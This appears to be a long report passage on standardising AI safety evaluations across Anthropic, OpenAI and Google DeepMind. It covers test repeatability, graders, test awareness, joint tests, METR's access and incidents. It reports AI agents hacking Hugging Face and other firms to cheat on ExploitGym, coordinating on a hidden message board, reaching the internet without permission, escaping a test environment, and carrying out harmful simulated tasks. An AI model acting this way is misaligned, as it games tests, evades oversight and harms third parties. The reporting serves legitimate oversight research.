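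Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, the stronger model's average Intercode score fell by about 39%. The weaker model's score hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings limited the randomness. Identical settings may therefore put some models at a disadvantage, and Seah and colleagues recommend tuning such settings for each model before the full test.

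The exercise also shows that the number of attempts matters a lot, because the result of a single attempt depended partly on luck for about half the tasks. Of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model solved 45 in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and the second model did so on 39.

Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of a broken test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If one lab corrects an error like that and another doesn't, they are no longer running the same test.

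### Tools and computing power

A model that acts as an agent needs a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across different scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web. Both estimates are imprecise, but their ranges don't overlap. On some tests, a lab can therefore change which model scores best by changing the scaffold.

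*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller comparison of three models with four scaffolds, on 15 customer-service tasks. OpenAI's older GPT-4o solved ten tasks with its best scaffold and six with its worst. But the score from a single run could vary by about two tasks by chance, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of the scaffold's effect.

In the 2025 hacking tests, by contrast, taking away a tool made little difference because the models found other ways to do the same work. Without the tool for running Python, for instance, they ran Python from the command line. One model used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode as a result. Under a tight token limit, the same change of scaffold would probably have lowered its score by a large amount.

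The right token limit also changes as models improve. Seah and colleagues warned that their finding about extra tokens might not hold for more capable models. The network's July 2026 guidance refers to later British work in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks. Even *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of larger token budgets and repeated submissions, used only one scaffold and calls its results a conservative lower bound. A standard that fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens in 2025, on good evidence at the time, could have understated later models' abilities.

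### Graders that disagree

Many tests now use an AI model to grade the answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one such test, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same 95 tasks and configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation came from the agent being tested and part from the grader, which wrote new marking criteria each time.

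If those scores follow a bell curve, two labs that each ran the test once would get results about six points apart on average. If each lab averaged four runs, the average gap would shrink to about three points. A lab that wanted a reassuring number could also run the test several times and publish the lowest score, so a standard should set the number of runs in advance.

AI graders also disagree with people. In the fraud and leakage tests, one grader differed from the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a second on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators counted that as a failure, but some AI graders passed it because the agent had not finished the task. Human annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send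 someone's personal data to a doctor.

Replacing the AI model that grades a test can change the scores again. *CARE-MH* (2026) examined mental health tests and found that newer GPT and Gemini graders consistently gave the same answers lower marks than their predecessors did. Labs could agree to keep using one version, but AI companies retire old models, so labs would need a grader that somebody can preserve, such as an open-weight model.

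*SafetyRepro* (2026) compared results across 612 combinations of models, alignment tests and settings, and found that model rankings could flip with the configuration. Labs may therefore disagree about which model is safest as well as about the exact scores.

### Models that notice the test

Even a perfectly repeatable test can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model would take a harmful shortcut in 10% of real cases but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of one lab's tests and 20% of another's, the first lab will measure a rate of 2% and the second 8%. With a limit of 5%, the model would pass at the first lab and fail at the second.

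The error can also go the other way. In the third joint exercise, some agents apparently realised that they were in a simulation and carried out the harmful task anyway, while warning against doing it for real. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, noting that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly". The annotators saw at least seven cases in English alone in which an agent seemed aware of the simulation. Much of this awareness came from unrealistic tools, such as an imitation GitHub search that did not support GitHub's usual commands.

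Testers can look for remarks like these in a transcript, but a model may notice a test without writing anything about it. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem. It asks evaluators to report any awareness they observe and discuss how it might have affected the result. More realistic tests would help, though some tests in 2026 turned out to be connected to real outside systems.

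Test awareness is a particular problem for a shared standard. If three labs use the same scenarios for years, descriptions of them will spread online and into training data, making the scenarios easier for future models to recognise. Labs could reduce this risk by agreeing on how to build realistic scenarios and then writing new ones for each model.

### Tests that become too easy

A test is "saturated" when nearly every model gets nearly everything right, so it no longer shows which model is more capable. The three institutes knew that GSM8K was probably saturated when they chose it for their pilot. Saturation did not matter for comparing methods, but once a model scores 96%, the test can show little about how much better the next model is.

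Tests of dangerous abilities can go from too hard to too easy within a couple of model generations. In July 2025, the two open-weight models in the joint exercise succeeded in only about 8% and 10% of their attempts on Cybench. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's Astra model met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI would probably learn little about such a model from puzzles like Cybench's. The comparison somewhat overstates the speed of change, because the two models in the exercise were not the strongest of their time.

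A model that fails a saturated test for a dangerous capability is still probably not dangerous in that way. But once every new frontier model passes the test, a lab can no longer use it to show that its model falls short of a threshold. The lab must find a harder test or rely on human uplift trials and expert judgement, which are more expensive and harder to standardise. A shared standard therefore needs a rule for when to retire a test. Without one, a lab could keep using an easy test that no longer gives any warning, or switch to a harder test just before its model shows the dangerous capability on the old one.

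Small tests give imprecise results even before they saturate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 74% to 89%. If the threshold were 85%, this result would not show whether the model had crossed it.

### Public tests and secret ones

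Anyone can run a public test, check it for errors and compare the results. Labs can also train on it, sometimes by accident when its questions are copied online and end up in training data. A model may then score well by remembering the answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a test whose official scaffold loaded demonstration examples that overlapped with the test's questions.

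Secret tests avoid much of this. ISED recommends withholding part of every test set, and notes that a small part may not be enough because a lab can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. The withheld part also serves as a control. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 public questions right but only 60 of 100 equally difficult secret ones. That gap is very unlikely to occur by chance and suggests that the model was trained on the public questions or close copies, whereas a five-point gap could easily occur by chance.

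Another reason to keep tests on weapons and cyberattacks secret is that the questions and answers may help an attacker. ISED would share them only with vetted recipients and give everyone else a description of how the evaluators made and checked the test, perhaps with some artificial examples.

Someone has to hold the secret questions, and the three labs would hardly trust one another to do it. ISED suggests impartial outsiders, including the network's own institutes. The keeper would also need to run the test without revealing the questions to the lab. Frontier models normally run on the lab's computers or a cloud provider's, so a lab could record the questions the first time its model was tested. To prevent this, the keeper would need either an enforceable promise that the lab won't keep records or secure computers that the lab does not control.

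Adan and colleagues found a similar problem in twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, data, funding or model access they relied on were at most partly independent. The same would be true of a standards body that wrote excellent secret tests but depended on the labs for everything else.

Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Evaluators discovered the wrong file name in Intercode because they could read the task and the transcripts. The organization that holds the test could publish old questions when it replaces them, which would let outsiders check the test's quality without helping anyone pass the next version.

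### Whether to standardise now

The evidence on elicitation, graders and saturation gives labs a respectable reason to wait. A standard written today might require a test that is useless in a year, a token limit that is too low or a grader that no longer exists. Labs might then aim for a good score on the official test and neglect dangers it misses. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches risk "encouraging gaming or limiting innovation". A shared test could also give every lab the same misleading result. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance.

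The institutes have standardised only the easier part of testing. Their July 2026 guidance covers automatically graded tests but not agents, attacks on safeguards, behaviour tests or human uplift trials. Several of the hardest questions about frontier models depend on the areas left out. The network plans to focus on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

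These differences are not a good argument against common reporting. In the pilot, the institutes found the cause of their disagreement on GSM8K because each had recorded its choices and was willing to share its code and transcripts. They did not need to agree on a single method beforehand. A lab could keep using its own tests and publish the number of attempts, token limit, scaffold, grader version and range of scores for each one. If a test became obsolete, the same reporting rule would apply to its replacement.

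The institutes' guidance recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way when they compare models, but it allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A standard built like this would fix the scoring and require each lab to show how hard it had tried. Labs would be free to use different prompts and improve their elicitation, and outsiders could see when a lab had made little effort.

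There is already some agreement on reporting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles that the network's members share, including stating the purpose of a test, reporting uncertainty and giving enough detail for others to repeat it. But their discussions with industry did not settle how flexible a reporting template should be. The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), wants evaluation science and best practice to develop "in parallel to longer-term standards". Labs could adopt common reporting now under that approach, but they could also use it as an excuse to postpone common tests indefinitely.

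A new replication would help show whether the principles work. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and collaborate on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If the two countries' institutes tested the same frontier model separately and compared results only afterwards, they could learn more about repeatability than the network did from its last two exercises.

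Common reporting may be easier to define than common tests, but labs have reasons to resist it. More than 100 researchers and other signatories asked for openness about methods and findings in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about outside evaluators who work inside the labs. Less than a month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. That concern has some basis where elicitation methods are involved. A lab could give its full methods to a trusted institute and publish only the settings and the spread of results, much as ISED proposes for sensitive tests, but the public would then have to trust the institute's judgment that two labs had tried equally hard.

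## Joint testing and technical cooperation between the labs

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Since then, researchers at the labs have released test software, written papers together and worked with the same outside evaluators. This work has spread tools and ideas but has not yet produced a test of dangerous abilities that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run in the same way.

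### The 2025 exchange

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already publicly available. Each lab relaxed some safeguards around its own models, such as filters, because they would have interfered with the tests. Google did not take part.

Neither lab adopted the other's tests. OpenAI ran its usual ones with as few changes as possible:

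| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password protection | Keep a secret contained in its hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Conflicting instructions | Obey the hidden instructions when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| StrongREJECT | Resist 60 forbidden requests, each disguised in about 20 ways | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude, mostly because of grading errors |
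| Maths tutor | Guide a student without giving away the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did best |
| Factual questions | Answer without looking anything up, or decline | Claude declined up to 70% of the time; OpenAI's reasoning models gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
| Scheming | Stay honest in 13 scenarios that reward deception, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did worse |

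Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety testing. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. No model from either lab seemed seriously misaligned.

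VentureBeat reported that Anthropic could not test o3-pro because the model was incompatible with Anthropic's testing software. Labs that want to test each other's models need compatible software before they can discuss thresholds.

### Why the scores do not rank the labs

OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, and its report gives good reasons for this, including how it collected its questions. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI's human testers looked for conversations in which particular models failed, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations word for word to the other models.

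A test made of tricks that fooled one model favors models that weren't used to choose the tricks. Suppose two models each fall for their own random 10% of all possible tricks. If a tester keeps only the tricks that fooled the first model, that model will fail all of them and the second will fail about 10%. Claude's narrow lead over o3 on this test is therefore weak evidence that Claude is better at following instructions.

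The scheming scenarios should also have favoured Claude, since OpenAI had developed almost all of them against its own smaller reasoning models. Yet OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models. OpenAI's models might have done slightly better than Claude on new scenarios, but 13 artificial scenarios are too few to say so with confidence.

The labs' models also take instructions differently. OpenAI's models have a separate channel for messages from developers who build products on them, and Claude had no equivalent. OpenAI left that channel out of the main maths tutor comparison to make it fairer. With the channel, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75, which was much better than GPT-4.1 had scored without it. A standard has to specify whether to test all models in the same setup or each model in the setup its customers use.

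OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures on StrongREJECT and decided that grading errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one case, the automatic grader passed Sonnet 4 for bluntly refusing to help a landlord discriminate against tenants, but failed Opus 4 for steering the landlord towards lawful criteria. These errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, so if OpenAI had published the raw scores without checking them, it would have made its rival's models look worse than they were.

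The labs would have to agree on how much to penalize wrong answers to the factual questions before they could agree on which model was more reliable, and better grading cannot settle that. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. If each wrong answer loses half a point, the first model scores 7.5 and the second scores 25. If each wrong answer loses two points, the first scores −15 and the second −50. OpenAI found roughly this pattern on one test, SimpleQA, where o3 and the two Claude models had similar ratios of right to wrong answers but the Claude models declined far more often.

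### What followed

OpenAI wrote that the exchange had led it to re-examine some of its own tests, but it did not announce changes to any of them. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but the exchange can't have had much influence on that model, which OpenAI released in early August 2025, only weeks before publishing the results. Most of Anthropic's criticisms concerned problems that OpenAI was already working on.

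The clearest benefit was that Anthropic tested areas OpenAI had not prioritised, including whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour, and conversations about spirituality and gratitude. A lab tends to test for the failures it has thought of, and a rival with different concerns can fill some of the gaps, which is a reason not to make all tests identical.

OpenAI also had a practical reason to want a standard. It found the tests fairly easy to run, but thought more standardised software would make the next round easier and that independent evaluators and government institutes were well placed to help standardise it.

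Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, according to the Techzine article, as quoted by the news digest Briefly. TechCrunch reported at the time that a different team at OpenAI had lost access, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the revocation was unrelated to the tests. Even so, a testing arrangement is fragile if it depends on a rival's ordinary customer terms.

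Labs do not seem to have held a second exchange of this kind, with or without Google. Instead, they have tested rivals' public models on their own. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified labels used to monitor AI. In an earlier project, members of its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between two principles. Anthropic reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them.

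A lab can study a rival's publicly available model on its own, but it needs the rival's help to test a model without its safeguards or before its release. In the 2025 exchange, the labs let each other test models without safeguards, but every model was already on sale, so neither lab gave the other any influence over a release.

### METR inside the labs

Outside evaluators can see more of a lab's work than a rival can, and one evaluator can work with several labs. METR has piloted frontier risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and its work in 2026 included a pilot on misalignment risk inside several developers. It has also attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents, to find weaknesses. In its November progress report, METR (2025) wrote that its work on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring would feed directly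 into companies' risk management.

METR has published more about Anthropic than about any other lab. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers AI automating research (METR 2026). METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

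An outside reviewer thus found faults in a lab's reasoning that readers could not have seen from the published conclusion. The episode also shows why agreement on a conclusion is a poor sign of agreement on methods.

The terms of METR's access to Anthropic changed during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of its August report on misalignment. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither. On October 15, Anthropic announced much closer access, which *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) compared to an employee's. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access as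 Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their risk analysis.

### The November assessment and its redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR spent eleven weeks on the work, used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

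Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic gave it: data on each stage of training, computing power, the test scores of internal models, estimates of how much AI speeds up staff, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

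METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

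These terms are sensible for a company protecting a secret, and much better than a veto. They also show how much competition limits cooperation. Anthropic's rivals can read METR's conclusion but not most of the evidence for it, so they can't easily repeat the analysis on their own data. If METR made the same assessment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it could compare all three labs without sharing their secrets with each other. So far it has published such an assessment only for Anthropic.

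Such a comparison would matter when judging whether a company has met a threshold in its own policy. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold acceleration with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were less tuned to public tests than other companies' models were. One condition in Anthropic's policy is that AI has doubled the rate of progress. An estimate of 1.9 is close enough to 2 that people could dispute whether the company has met that condition, while 1.4 is well short of it.

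METR and Anthropic also read the existing threshold differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. They disagreed even though they were applying one company's rule to that company's own data. If three labs adopted the same rule, they would need someone to settle such disputes, or each lab would soon be applying its own version.

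### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs' main standing channel for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Unlike the 2025 exchange, the Forum includes Google.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in frontier models, threats to them, and abilities that cause concern. A lab that discovers a way around its own safeguards, for example, can warn the others before criminals try it on their models. This is useful, and labs have good reason to do it, because the lab that gives the warning loses little and may later need one itself. The agreement is much less help in creating a shared standard, because a lab can share everything it finds without changing how it tests.

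The Forum's technical reports come closer to common methods. In 2025 it published a series on how companies assess dangerous abilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use third-party assessments. Such reports give engineers a shared vocabulary and can help companies learn good practices from each other. But members can ignore this guidance without being fined or losing their membership. Because the members compete, the reports also tend to define acceptable practice broadly enough to suit all of them. Unlike the nuclear industry's INPO, the Forum does not inspect or grade its members.

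OpenAI produced its own playbook for third-party evaluations in May 2026. Other labs could copy it, as happened with frontier safety policies, especially if evaluators start asking every lab for the same terms. But the playbook does not bind OpenAI's rivals, and evaluators may hesitate to treat rules written by a company they test as neutral.

### How methods travel between engineers

Shared software is the most concrete route. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for writing and running tests. METR and Apollo Research have moved work to it. The public collection of tests for Inspect includes dangerous-capability tasks from Google DeepMind and OpenAI's SimpleQA, so anyone can run tests from two of the three labs in one program. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which is built on Inspect. In Petri, one AI model holds long conversations with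 the model under test and another grades the transcripts. Anthropic had used a similar automated auditor on OpenAI's models that summer. For the launch, it ran Petri on 14 models from several developers, with 111 starting scenarios.

If two labs use the same program, they avoid the kind of disagreement that gave Singapore and the United States different scores on the same maths test. They still have to choose the same prompts, number of attempts and token limit. Shared software makes it easier for labs to adopt a common method but doesn't require them to, and public code does not include the most sensitive tests for weapons.

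Joint papers can spread an idea quickly. In July 2025, researchers from all three labs and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which argues that reading a model's written reasoning is useful for catching bad intentions but fragile, because later training methods could make that reasoning less informative. The paper asks developers to measure how well outsiders can monitor their models' reasoning and to publish the results in system cards. OpenAI released a set of tests for this in December 2025, and METR has published early work on its own tests. The labs had agreed on what to measure within months, but they still had no shared test for it.

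A second paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), went further into method. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve published defences against attacks on language models, adapting each attack to the defence instead of using a fixed list. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Adapting attacks in this way would be a good requirement for a standard, because a lab that tries only old attacks will overestimate its defences. However, no lab has to test this way, and the researchers did not commit their employers to anything.

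Engineers also carry methods with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI until May 2024, then joined Anthropic and said his new team would work on several of the same problems, including how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the October 2025 paper, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic that year. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR.

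These moves show that people take research topics from one lab to another. There is much less evidence that they have taken particular dangerous-capability tests with them, and confidentiality agreements would discourage anyone from disclosing it. Shared origins are not enough to produce shared rules. Five years after its founders left OpenAI, Anthropic still measured help with biological weapons against a different baseline from OpenAI's.

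The work of outside evaluators offers better evidence of shared methods. OpenAI designed its scheming scenarios with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and then ran them on Anthropic's Claude. The UK's AI Security Institute has also used one test on two labs' models. In the summer of 2026, it put AI agents in simulated computer networks and told them to break into three connected environments while leaving certain other systems alone. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved one or more models from another lab. The counts can't be used to rank the labs, since one may have had many more attempts than the other. But both labs' models faced the same tester, task and definition of a violation, which neither lab could have arranged by testing only its own models.

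The weakness of relying on shared evaluators is that each lab decides what they can see and publish, so the terms can differ between labs even if the evaluators use the same methods.

### A shared danger in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement, published on both companies' websites (Anthropic, 2026), that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and noted that newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share them.

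*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) called the joint statement rare. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), it came after a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets. Both labs had reported their findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

The companies also announced the same precautions. Both restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and kept their methods secret. They are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

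This case offered the most favourable conditions for the labs to act on their shared interest in avoiding catastrophe. The danger was specific, and both labs had seen evidence of it. Each depends on the same cryptography as everyone else, so neither could gain much by leaving the problem to its rival. Moving to new cryptographic standards also protects a company's own systems whatever the other company does. Few of the dangers that safety tests look for have all these features.

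The two labs went beyond exchanging findings and coordinated their response. They did not announce a common test of cryptographic ability or a level at which a model would be too dangerous to release, and Google did not sign the statement. Secrecy makes sense here, but it also makes a common test harder, because if neither lab reveals how it found the weaknesses, neither can check whether the other's models would have found them with the same effort. The government has received reports from both labs and may be the only party able to compare them.

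## What incidents, press reports and campaigns have changed

Outside pressure has visibly changed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish and how closely they monitor their own tests. There is much less evidence that it has changed which tests they run or where they set their thresholds.

### Short testing times and a late model card

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety-testing a model from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

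When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which came out four days after the story. OpenAI must have started writing it before the story appeared, so the story can hardly have caused it. The framework was also a poor answer to a complaint about how long testers had, because it sets out what OpenAI tests for. A short schedule does not prove that the tests were weak, since automated tests can finish in hours, but nobody can run a serious human uplift trial in a few days. Kahn reports that Demis Hassabis later proposed a common minimum, in July 2026, under which labs would submit their models to an outside body at least 30 days before release.

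Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. The newsletter Transformer noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta published such reports, and that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, then reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager".

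Part of the dispute was about what counts as a release. Google called the model a "preview", and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists what they wanted:

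- a definition of deployment as the moment when the public can use a model;
- safety reports on a set timeline for every release;
- the names of all government agencies and outside groups that tested the model, with the dates of their tests.

The lawmakers also complained that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing. In its reply, Google DeepMind indicated that the institute had.

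Google has since published at least one card on time. Its card for Gemini 3.6 Flash is dated July 21, 2026, the day Google released the model, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. Press coverage may not have caused this, because California and the European Union introduced disclosure rules in the meantime. Not all of Google's rivals became stricter. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

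Publicity seems better at enforcing a rule that labs have already accepted than at creating a new one. Google had promised to report publicly on its models, so a journalist only had to notice that a document was missing. The story about OpenAI depended on anonymous staff, and there was no agreed testing period that outsiders could hold the company to. Even an accepted rule leaves gaps if each company decides for itself what counts as a "preview" or a "frontier model".

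### The breach at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into its computers. The company did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had searched other companies' systems for the answers.

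Reuters then reported, citing sources, that OpenAI had not noticed the break-in for a week; Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists the story among its references. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published a month later, is consistent with this, dating the break-in to July 11 and the alert that led to its discovery to July 19. More damagingly, it also reported that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this earlier behavior was.

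OpenAI had been monitoring its models' written reasoning during much of their training and internal use, but not during these evaluations. It now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

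OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI described the result as "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

The investigation found that before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. An agent that cannot solve a task honestly has more reason to look for a way to cheat, so a shared test needs a rule for tasks that may have no solution.

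OpenAI also wrote a new test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around an ExploitGym task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. For example, a model that attacks the infrastructure in 5% of runs in a bare research setup might do so in fewer than one run in 2,000 in the product setup. Anthropic also uses ExploitGym, and a shared version of this test would have to specify the setup.

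It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's response came from embarrassment. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which was reason enough to improve security even without publicity. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reports. OpenAI also cited the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a reason for stricter safeguards.

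A lab can also act before outsiders criticize it. Kahn describes another unreleased OpenAI model, which spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment to post a result on GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's deployment, built new safeguards and then published its own account of the episode, admitting that its existing evaluations had not captured this kind of risk.

### Rivals searched their own records

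After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. On July 30 it reported that three of its models had compromised three organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were doing a hacking exercise with Irregular, an outside testing firm, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that some of their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

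Of all the cases, this one is the best evidence that one lab's bad news changes what its rivals do. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's admission. But the other labs also learned from the news what kind of accident to look for, and they might have done the same search if OpenAI had warned them privately through the Frontier Model Forum. Publicity probably had more effect on whether they announced what they found than on whether they searched.

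Anthropic's first search missed an incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company announced a fourth case on September 9 and had by then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder ones.

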